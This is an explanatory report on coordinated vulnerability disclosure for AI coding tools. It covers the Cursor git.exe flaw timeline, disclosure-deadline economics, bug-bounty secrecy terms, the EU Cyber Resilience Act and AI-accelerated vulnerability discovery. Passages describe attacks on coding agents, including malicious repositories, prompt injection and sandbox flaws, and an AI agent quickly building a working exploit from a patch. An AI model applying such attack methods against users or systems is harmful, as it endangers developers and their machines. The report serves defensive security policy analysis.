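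Cursor was right that the flaw affected only some of its users. But the file name did not hinder an attack, because the attacker chooses it and a developer who clones a repository receives whatever its author put there. Mindgard's second post, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026), pointed out that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Most users had therefore never made the decision about trust that Cursor's argument assumes they made. Mindgard also distinguished between what a vendor pays for and what it fixes. Cursor can exclude a flaw from its bounty for any reason, but its customers may still need it fixed.

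Mindgard's account has weak points too. Mindgard puts the number of releases Cursor shipped during the wait at more than 70 in one place and more than 197 in another. More importantly, its evidence that the flaw was still there was 75 days old when it published. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that the newest version the company had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April. By July, Cursor had reached 3.11.

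### When did Cursor fix it?

There are three possible dates for the fix. Cursor told reporters that it had addressed the flaw on 13 July (Cyber Security News, *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks*, 2026). *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also places the patch shortly before publication.

In its August update, however, Cursor announced the fix and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Version 3.13.25 had already come out at the end of July. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), an outside site's release log, lists 3.13.21 as the newest version on 27 July and shows 3.14.7 replacing 3.13.25 on 31 July. Users could therefore install the fix 13 to 17 days after Mindgard published, and roughly seven and a half months after the first report.

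The July date is hard to reconcile with Cursor's statements at the time. The day after publication, It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who had told the news site Dark Reading "we are addressing this". Cursor's forum post of 15 July did not mention a fix either, although a finished one would have been its best answer to Mindgard. Tech Dev Notes recorded that morning that most users were still on version 3.11.19.

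Cursor may have changed the code on 13 July and released it later, or made a partial change first. Alternatively, an earlier version may already have had the whole fix, and Cursor may have named 3.13.25 to be safe. One customer's test supports an early fix, but the customer did not name the version. Someone could settle this by opening a harmless test project in each July release.

The customer described that test in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum. The customer's security team had stopped the company's developers from using Cursor when the news broke, and would not accept press reports as proof of a fix. Cursor confirmed in the thread that it had changed how the editor finds Git. The editor now uses a checked, full path to Git and refuses any copy inside the open folder.

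The flaw's catalogue number, CVE-2026-63093, came from VulnCheck, a security company that can issue such numbers, rather than from Cursor. VulnCheck reserved the number the day after Mindgard published, and it released the record on 17 July. The record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), credits Mindgard and gives a severity score of 8.8, or 8.7 under the newer version of the scoring system. It was of limited use to a company checking its laptops. As last updated on 28 July, it listed 3.2.16 as the affected version and did not list a fixed one. It also marked every unlisted version as affected by default, so a scanner could miss version 3.11 or raise a false alarm about a repaired version, depending on which field it read.

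### Did publication cause the fix?

Mindgard saw no progress in the seven months before publication. About two weeks after publication, Cursor released the version it tells people to install. The timing suggests that publication mattered, but doesn't prove it.

If Cursor's date of 13 July is correct, publication cannot have caused the change, though the prospect of it might have. Mindgard had told HackerOne six weeks earlier that it planned to go public, but Mindgard's timeline does not show whether HackerOne told Cursor. Cursor had another reason to act. In early June the security company Cymulate had published the same kind of flaw in several AI tools, including Cursor's command-line version. The Hacker News reports that Cursor had closed Cymulate's report after eight days, saying that such findings "lack an attack vector".

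Cursor has also fixed flaws quickly without this kind of pressure. It fixed the DuneSlide sandbox flaws 42 days after Cato Networks reported them privately. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another flaw that Cursor fixed in three days, before closing the report as merely informative. The long wait over the git.exe flaw was therefore probably due more to a lost or low-priority report than to a difficult repair. Publication is a good remedy for that sort of delay because it alerts people besides those who triage reports.

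Publication had a much clearer effect on what Cursor said. The company took a public position within a day, after leaving Mindgard's questions unanswered since January. The CVE identifier followed two days later, and Cursor eventually answered a customer's questions about the fix directly.

Nobody can tell from this case whether going public made users safer in the meantime. If the fix arrived with 3.13.25, attackers had full instructions for about two weeks while users had only workarounds, such as opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. On 17 July CISA recorded a working demonstration but no known attacks. Attackers may have known the technique already, since a similar flaw had affected another Git tool in 2020.

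In January, Mindgard could have first published a notice without technical details, like those Project Zero now publishes. That would have let Cursor's customers ask about the report six months earlier while giving attackers much less information.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Security researcher Johann Rehberger put pressure on many vendors at once in August 2025. Nearly every day, he published a post about flaws he had already reported privately in AI products, mostly coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the announcement on his blog, says that many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering. Some flaws still had no fix when the series began.

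Embrace The Red's closing list, *Wrap Up*, contains 29 posts. It can't be used to calculate a fix rate because it doesn't give the status of each flaw, some posts cover several flaws, and the last presents a demonstration virus. Only two titles, both about the coding agent Amp, report a fix.

The series is better evidence about private reporting than about publication. The quick fixes came before Rehberger published anything, so publication could have influenced those vendors only if they expected it. Measuring the effect of publication itself would require checking how soon the vendors that had ignored him acted after August.

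Bad publicity did not lead Cognition to respond quickly in one later case. Seven of the 29 posts concerned Windsurf and Devin, coding tools that Cognition now owns. The following year, Cognition still took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report about Windsurf.

### Why would a vendor wait?

Economists attribute the delay to vendors' incentives. When attackers use a flaw, most of the loss falls on the vendor's customers. The vendor loses some sales and reputation, but it pays the full cost of a rushed repair, so it has reason to wait longer than would be best for society as a whole.

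Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, turned this into a model with two decisions. A public body such as CERT/CC first decides how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor, knowing that date, then decides when to release its patch. In simplified form, the vendor minimises

*cost of the repair + s × users' losses*

where *s* is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears. Society as a whole would minimise the same sum with *s* equal to 1. Users can lose money even while the flaw is secret, because attackers may find it independently, but they lose it faster once the flaw is public and unpatched.

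As an invented example, suppose users lose $2,000 a day while a flaw is secret and $10,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears 20% of those losses and pays more for a faster repair.

| Time to fix | Cost of repair | Users' losses, no deadline | Vendor's total, no deadline | Users' losses, 90-day deadline | Vendor's total, 90-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $300,000 | $60,000 | $312,000 | $60,000 | $312,000 |
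| 90 days | $150,000 | $180,000 | $186,000 | $180,000 | $186,000 |
| 180 days | $60,000 | $360,000 | $132,000 | $1,080,000 | $276,000 |

A fix at 90 days has the lowest total cost, $330,000, counting the repair and all of the users' losses. Without a deadline, the vendor takes 180 days because that costs it only $132,000. With a 90-day disclosure deadline, taking 180 days would leave the flaw public and unfixed for three months and cost the vendor $276,000, so it finishes on day 90.

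With the same numbers, a deadline can fail because it is too short. If the finder allows only 30 days, the vendor's cheapest choice is still to finish on day 90, leaving the flaw public and unfixed for 60 days. Users then lose $660,000, far more than with no deadline. A deadline can also fail because the vendor bears too little of the loss. The 90-day deadline changes the vendor's decision only if the vendor's share of the loss is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, the vendor takes 180 days anyway, and the deadline leaves users worse off. Above 50%, it would have finished by day 90 without a deadline.

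Arora, Telang and Xu likewise found that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, and that a shorter period of secrecy can make them patch sooner. In their analysis, publication does less harm if some users can protect themselves with a workaround, so the public body can set an earlier date. But users who can't apply the workaround may be worse off. This is a concern with Cursor, because a company with managed laptops can block programs from running in project folders, while a student working alone may never hear of the problem.

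The customer who paused their use of Cursor is a small example of how publication can shift the harm from a flaw onto the vendor. But Mindgard's timeline shows no announced deadline before June, so Cursor faced little of this pressure for most of the seven months.

### What happened to patching speed?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public vulnerability database, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after they became public. Making a flaw public multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. In a hypothetical case, a vendor with a 4% chance of patching a secret flaw in any week would have about a 10% chance once the flaw was public. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait would fall from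 25 weeks to 10.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects moved faster than commercial vendors. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not choose at random which flaws became public. Finders may be more likely to publish flaws that are easy to explain, and those flaws may also be easier to fix. This probably does not explain all of the effect of disclosure, because the effect is large.

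Under Project Zero's firm deadline, vendors fixed about 97% of the flaws within the 90 days or the grace period. The cluster of fixes in the grace period suggests that vendors were working towards the deadline. But there is no comparison group, and most of these vendors were large companies that knew Project Zero would publish the flaws when time ran out.

Fixes also sped up while the deadline stayed the same. Ryan Schoen (2022) reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Something other than the deadline must have helped, perhaps better tools for releasing updates.

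### Do attackers speed up too?

Publishing a flaw to get a faster patch helps users only if attackers don't gain more from the publication than users do. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected those users. After disclosure, however, the number of attacks increased by a factor of between two and 100,000. Attackers already knew about all of these flaws, so the figures may not apply to a flaw that only an honest researcher has found.

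*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws published in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, using alerts from a security company's clients. After full disclosure, attacks started earlier and reached more of the possible targets, although the total number of attacks did not change. This is a good argument for publishing a warning before the full details, as long as the warning is enough to get the vendor to fix the flaw.

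### Do these findings apply to AI developer tools?

The older studies apply fairly well to a flaw like Cursor's, which was an ordinary programming mistake with a known repair. Publication may be less risky now in one respect, because a vendor like Cursor can get a fix to users in days. Cursor went from version 3.11 to 3.14 in the second half of July. Many vendors in the older studies could not deliver fixes that quickly, and their customers often had to find and install each patch themselves.

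The findings apply much less well to prompt injection. A deadline works by making delay worse for the vendor, but no vendor can yet fix prompt injection completely, however much it spends. Publication can still push a vendor to add an approval step or restrict what the agent can access. If the vendor does neither, more people know about the flaw and users have only whatever workarounds the finder can suggest.

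The vendors differ too. Project Zero mostly deals with companies that have security teams, while more than a third of AI vendors in the Edinburgh study had no public channel for reports. A deadline has little effect on a company that doesn't read the email announcing it, and Anomaly didn't monitor its address for OpenCode reports. The theory fits volunteer maintainers of free MCP servers less well. They bear almost none of their users' losses, so the model predicts that a deadline would have little effect on them, yet open-source projects fixed flaws faster in the 2010 study. Maintainers may be motivated by pride in their work or embarrassment about a public flaw rather than by financial losses.

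## What do finders and vendors gain or lose by publishing?

Finders usually gain money, reputation or new customers from publishing a flaw. Vendors get extra work and bad publicity, and their benefits are harder to see. European law has required vendors to report certain attacks to the authorities since September 2026. From December 2027 it will also require many of them to publish the flaws they fix.

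### What finders gain

Bug bounties pay for private reports, whether or not the flaws are ever made public. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Contests can pay more. Compass Security won $40,000 for its Codex flaw, while OpenAI's top base reward for a critical flaw in a core product is now $30,000. But a contest has a fixed date, so a finder may delay reporting a flaw for weeks in order to enter it.

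Academics need papers, and a study of one attack on many products is usually easier to publish than a report of a single bug. Conferences also have deadlines, which can clash with an embargo.

Publishing a flaw advertises a security company's work. Wiz, OX Security, Mindgard and AIR all sell products or services related to the flaws they described. A bounty of a few thousand dollars may be worth less to such a company than the freedom to publish.

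These incentives affect how finders present their work. Names such as GhostApproval, DuneSlide and Plugin4Shell attract attention. The Codex flaw from Pwn2Own, known only by a number, did not need that attention, though it might have deserved it. Names also make flaws easier to look up. Plugin4Shell had no CVE identifier when AIR published it, so its name was the only convenient search term.

High severity scores are a bigger problem. LayerX's 10.0 for Claude's desktop extensions, Pillar's 9.8 for OpenCode's sign-in flaw and the 9.8 that Ravia defended for DuneSlide all left out an action the victim had to take. A higher rating can also earn the finder more money, since GitHub's public programme pays twice as much for a critical flaw as for a high one.

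Large exposure estimates also attract attention. OX's estimate of 200,000 servers and LayerX's estimate of 10,000 users were upper limits, but they made simple headlines. A company that guesses too high risks little, because outsiders rarely have the data to correct it. Vendors have the opposite bias, since a lower severity score means paying a smaller reward and alarming customers less.

### Is publicity the finder's only leverage?

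Finders can reply that vendors ignore modest reports. Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it*, discusses a finder's options when a vendor handles a report badly. The finder can give up, but the vendor will hardly notice because other people will keep sending reports. Palant thinks complaining to the bounty platform "rarely changes anything". That leaves public criticism, which also warns other researchers.

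Cursor's handling of the git.exe flaw supports this view, since the company took a public position only after Mindgard published. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which orders US civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, describes how people who cannot find an official channel may turn to their own social networks, as Mindgard did on LinkedIn.

Finders can sometimes get a vendor to act without publicity. Cato Networks got Cursor to reopen the DuneSlide report by writing directly to its security team. The need for attention explains why a finder might inflate a severity score, but an inflated score can still do harm. Many companies patch in order of severity, so they may fix an exaggerated flaw before a more dangerous one.

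### What publishing costs a vendor, and what it brings in

Writing and checking an advisory takes engineers' time away from the product, which matters in a market where vendors release new versions every few days. An advisory also brings questions from customers, gives attackers a hint about where to look, and adds to the vendor's count of known flaws.

Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal measured the damage to vendors' reputations in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its software became public. The fall was larger when the vendor had no patch ready, was small, or had strong competitors.

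This gives vendors a reason to dislike publicity, but also a reason to cooperate with finders so that they can release a fix when the flaw is made public. The result may not apply well to coding agents, because it is based on publicly traded software companies two decades ago, and a flaw in Copilot is unlikely to move the share price of a company as large as Microsoft.

Business buyers give vendors a more direct reason to publish. One customer stopped its developers from using Cursor, and an official advisory could have shortened that pause. But this is a single case, and the customer's security team acted only because the flaw was already public. If Cursor had silently fixed the flaw before anyone wrote about it, the team would have had no reason to complain.

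Buyers can ask for more before they sign a contract. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes in a recital (an explanatory passage) that any organisation may set stricter security requirements for the products it buys. It also says governments buying software should consider how well the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. A large customer could therefore insist on advisories for every security fix, including those the vendor's own staff find.

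### How bounty terms keep finders quiet

Some vendors avoid publicity by requiring silence from anyone who takes part in their bounty. For one of its main types of bounty, Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, expects nondisclosure if a programme's rules are ambiguous or do not mention disclosure. In that case, "no submissions may be publicly disclosed at any time". Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, researchers accept the platform's conditions when they obtain a username, before they have found anything.

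The terms also cover ownership. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, quotes a clause in which researchers assign to Bugcrowd "any and all of your Testing Results and rights thereto". The blogger concludes that the vendor ends up owning the report. The quoted clause names only Bugcrowd, so whether the vendor owns the report depends on Bugcrowd's agreement with the vendor.

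HackerOne, which hosts the bounties of Anthropic and Cursor, leaves more of the disclosure rules to each customer. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* require researchers to follow each programme's settings and policies when they ask to disclose a report. According to HackerOne, a fully disclosed report in a private programme becomes visible to the other hackers in that programme, not to the public.

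HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, which covers a service that uses vetted researchers, has the strictest terms. Researchers may not disclose a report, or even name the customer, without the customer's "explicit written approval". The customer could take direct action against a researcher who breaks the rules.

Private programmes have legitimate uses. A vendor may want outsiders to test an unreleased product, or to look for jailbreaks that it cannot yet fix completely. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that it periodically runs private bounties. Keeping a flaw secret is much harder to justify once the vendor has fixed it or decided not to.

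Rejected reports are the most troubling case. According to binreaper, HackerOne's provision for disclosure after 180 days does not seem to cover reports that a vendor has closed as "informative" or not applicable. Anthropic labelled the November report about its VS Code extension "informative". If binreaper is right, a vendor could reject a report, leave the behaviour unchanged and still object to publication.

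Whether a finder may publish can depend on the exact wording of a vendor's terms. OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, in a copy from July 2024, required finders to keep details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to give authorisation within 90 days, but the finder had no right to publish if it took longer. In a policy page from June 2026, OpenAI instead asks finders not to publicise details "while we are working on a fix". A finder could reasonably argue that this request lapses when OpenAI rejects the report.

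Critics have objected to nondisclosure terms in bug bounties for years. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security consultancy Luta Security, told TechTarget's Alexander Culafi that the nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted". She said the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements "in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed at all". *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) quotes another critic, who complained that bounty platforms did not hold companies to a 90-day deadline.

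Moussouris's remark may partly explain why so many published accounts of flaws in AI developer tools come from security companies. A firm that wants publicity can refuse the bounty, report by email and set its own deadline. An independent researcher who needs the money is more likely to accept the terms and stay quiet, so the public hears more from finders with something to sell. GitHub pays invited researchers more, which could strengthen this effect if their terms are stricter than the public ones.

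### The legal risk of reporting without a safe harbour

A researcher who tests a vendor's systems without permission may break the law, even with good intentions. CISA and its partners name two relevant American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Testing a coding agent on one's own laptop probably carries less legal risk than testing a hosted service, which runs on someone else's computers.

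The agencies offer sample wording for a safe harbour, in which the supplier declares research authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the supplier's policy. In the Edinburgh study, most of the policies that did not mention AI had no safe harbour.

Where this protection exists, it covers only research that complies with the policy, so a finder who publishes without a required permission may lose it. OpenAI's 2024 rules also banned "threats, or other tactics to elicit a response under duress". A researcher without a lawyer might hesitate to mention even a routine 90-day disclosure deadline, though setting one is not extortion.

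One vendor also cannot promise that another will not sue, which is awkward for AI developer tools because an attack may pass through one company's MCP server, another's editor and a third's model. The agencies' sample only commits the supplier to saying publicly that it authorised the research. GitHub goes further in its bounty's safe harbour. It gets the other company's written commitment not to sue or contact the police over a report before passing on even anonymous details of it.

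### What the 2026 guidance asks of vendors

CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and their partners sided with finders on confidentiality in the guide they published on 15 July 2026. They tell suppliers to avoid "blanket disclosure restrictions" such as nondisclosure agreements. They also advise suppliers who use an outside bounty platform to check that its policies do not prohibit coordinated disclosure. By that standard, a vendor on Bugcrowd should replace the default terms with its own.

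Other advice in the guide also applies to the disputes of 2026. It says that suppliers assessing a flaw should not assume customers have turned on recommended protections. Cursor did something close to this when it pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that was off by default. The agencies also want the widest possible scope for testing, because attackers ignore arbitrary limits. They want a reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report.

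The guide suggests considering public credit and bug bounties, and recommends that suppliers put advisories where anyone can read them without logging in. It also recommends that staff tell senior management about recurring classes of flaw. Reporting these could matter more than any bounty, because managers decide whether to delay a release.

None of this is compulsory. The NSA (2026) announcement says suppliers are "strongly encouraged" to keep their programmes in line with the guidance. A vendor that ignores the advice faces no penalty unless its customers care. The guide mentions one binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, but overstates it by saying that it requires disclosure policies from all suppliers operating in the European Union. The Act leaves out many cloud services and much free software, and its requirement to have a disclosure policy does not start until December 2027.

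### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union, including products from American companies. Its requirements take effect in two stages.

| Situation | What the manufacturer must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | Send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | 11 September 2026 |
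| A severe security incident affects the product | Meet the same first two deadlines, then send a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification | 11 September 2026 |
| Somebody reports a flaw | Have a contact address, follow a coordinated disclosure policy and fix the flaw "without delay" | 11 December 2027 |
| The manufacturer releases a security fix | Publish a description of the flaw, the affected product, the impact, the severity and what users should do | 11 December 2027 |
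| The manufacturer finds a flaw in a component it uses | Tell whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written | 11 December 2027 |

The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting platform was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The authorities do not normally publish these reports, but the manufacturer must also inform affected users. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may inform them itself.

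A finder's demonstration does not trigger the reporting duty. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Wiz's tests of GhostApproval and Mindgard's tests of Cursor would not count as exploitation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *CRA reporting obligations* that a media report or customer complaint can start the reporting period. A finder who publishes evidence of real attacks can therefore put a vendor under a 24-hour deadline.

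The duties that start in 2027 would affect more of the cases in this field. If OpenCode's maker counted as a manufacturer, it could no longer describe a security fix as a refactor and publish nothing. The Act lets a manufacturer delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the patch, which is similar to Project Zero's practice. But the publication duty does not mention CVE identifiers, so a vendor might comply by posting a notice on its own website that scanners never read.

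The European Union can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €600 million. But the Act does not bring its article on fines into force early, so these penalties appear to start in December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty they enforce.

### Does the Act cover cloud and open-source tools?

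The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers a coding agent or editor that a vendor sells for installation on a developer's computer, but probably not an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, explains that software executed remotely is usually outside the Act. A separate directive on network security covers larger cloud providers.

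Many AI developer tools combine the two. The Act counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Anthropic's model service therefore probably counts as part of Claude Code. When Cursor sends a request to another company's model, the Act probably covers Cursor's servers but not the other company's service.

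Whether the Act covers open-source software depends mainly on whether someone makes money from it. Charging for the program brings it within the Act, and so can using a free program to sell other products or services. Optional paid support or an ordinary donation link alone does not. Orrick adds that the Act doesn't cover individuals who give software away, which exempts many volunteers who maintain MCP servers.

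Companies and foundations that support free software for commercial use may count as "stewards", with lighter duties. They must have a security policy that encourages good handling of vulnerabilities, and they must report some attacks, but authorities cannot fine them. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards have to report only "once applicable", which is December 2027 according to the Act's dates. OpenCode is hard to classify because its maker gives the agent away but also runs a hosted service.

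The reporting duty already covers existing products, and Addleshaw Goddard says it continues after the vendor stops supporting them. The duties to run a disclosure policy and publish fixes apply to a product already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the vendor substantially modifies it after that date. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risks. Coding agents gain new abilities so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, but vendors may argue about which release ended the exemption.

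The details may still change. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes. In March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) recorded that Germany had not finished reviewing the plan. A separate draft from July would give the bodies writing the Act's technical standards two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). In September, Orrick still gave 11 December 2027 as the Act's main starting date.

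### Which incentives stay the same?

The Act will give the companies it covers more reason to announce their patches and read the vulnerability reports they receive. It does much less about flaws that a vendor declines to fix. The duty to publish begins when a security update becomes available, so a vendor that rejects a report as outside its threat model has no fix to announce. The duty to repair vulnerabilities may even give vendors another reason to reject borderline reports.

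A less prominent requirement could limit this. Manufacturers will have to tell users about foreseeable uses and misuses of the product that may create significant security risks. Opening a stranger's repository in a coding agent is a clearly foreseeable risk. A vendor that holds users responsible for the consequences would then have to explain the danger in the product's instructions, which Anthropic did not do after rejecting Wiz's report.

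The Act gives finders another way to report a flaw if the vendor does not respond. Anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to a national response team or to ENISA, which planned to open its platform to such reports some time after 11 September. Reporting creates no new legal duties for the finder, but it gives no immunity from prosecution. The Act does not require vendors to offer a safe harbour or a reward, or to let a finder publish.

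Neither the Act nor the agencies' guide discourages finders from exaggerating. Security companies will still gain when a vulnerability they report has a memorable name and a severity score near 10. Vendors could make exaggeration less effective by publishing their own account on the same day as the finder. If it included the affected versions, the conditions an attack needs and any evidence of exploitation, customers and journalists could compare it with the finder's claims.

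## How has AI changed the timing of disclosure?

The usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumptions that maintainers can deal with a report by then and that attackers need time to turn a fix into a working attack. AI has weakened both assumptions. Models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers can use models to study a fix as soon as it becomes public.

### How far have fixes fallen behind?

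Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table compares figures from May and November. The May figures come from Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

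| Stage | What it counts | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | Findings that an outside security firm judged to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to a project's maintainers | 1,596, to 281 projects | 5,087, to 680 projects |
| Patched | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

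A finding can skip stages. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that some may be false. Meanwhile, many confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had had time to do it.

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. These are not final fix rates, because each new report raises the total immediately, while a fix takes time. In May, many maintainers were still within the period Anthropic allows before it publishes. Some reports are also duplicates or describe flaws that maintainers will never fix.

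Calculating a true fix rate would require following the 1,596 reports from May until maintainers had fixed or rejected each one. The dashboard does not give that rate, but its totals imply that between 97 and 629 of those flaws, or roughly 6% to 39%, had a fix by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, so these limits are approximate.

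Anthropic attributes the delay to the limited number of people who can check reports and write and deploy patches. VulnCheck warns that a long queue is dangerous because other researchers will probably find many of the same flaws independently, and attackers may too.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When it eventually releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This helps keep Anthropic honest about what it found, but it does not help users protect themselves.

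### What happened to curl?

During 2025, curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, received a growing number of false reports written with AI. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that people soon stopped admitting to using AI and that banned users could open new accounts. curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

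The false reports then largely stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involves AI and that junk is no longer the problem. About 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but models were also improving, so it is hard to know how much ending it helped.

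Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg saying that curl was getting more than one security report a day by May, twice the 2025 rate. The project took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email that about ten new reports a day had arrived over a weekend and the days after it.

In November, curl received 45 reports at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

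| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Claude had therefore found a real problem in the code in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard shows a much higher rate, with outside firms confirming 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two figures measure different things. OSS Scanner sends reports that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

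Even a correct report about a trivial bug takes time. Stenberg complains that the reports are far too long, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed 13 days after they arrived. Many AI-written reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The curl project can't ignore minor reports of real vulnerabilities, because a finder who appeals can get a CVE identifier from someone else.

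Smaller projects report similar pressure. rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. *28th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, as saying that about 75% contained something worth looking at. He also says that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days, so he has to release fixes before they have identifiers. Among large companies, GitHub has cut its public rewards, and Google has stopped taking some reports through its open-source bounty.

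### Can attackers use a fix within ten minutes?

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder that a server is meant to share. The person who found it had used Anthropic's Claude Fable model.

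In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes opening a public pull request, a proposed code change that others can review, to fix a security flaw. He expected a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he opened the pull request, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

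This is possible, but one server's logs cannot prove it. Flaws of this type are among the oldest on the web, and scanners routinely test websites for them, so the timing could be a coincidence. Comparing the logs with those from earlier weeks and from other websites would help determine whether it was. The requests were only attempts, and they do not show whether an AI model wrote them.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. Before studying the patch, he asked an AI agent to look for the same general kind of flaw in the affected code. Claude refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also built a working attack on a local server in under a minute. He already knew which code to examine, but anyone who sees a public fix would know that too.

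In a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4 attacked 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them (about 13) when it had the public description and 7% (about one) when it did not. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may need the description less.

Two of his other examples involve AI developer tools. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, an editor for interactive Python documents, nine hours after its advisory appeared, although nobody had published a demonstration of the exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, the first attempt came after 20 hours. A company that waits for its weekly update may be attacked before it installs the fix.

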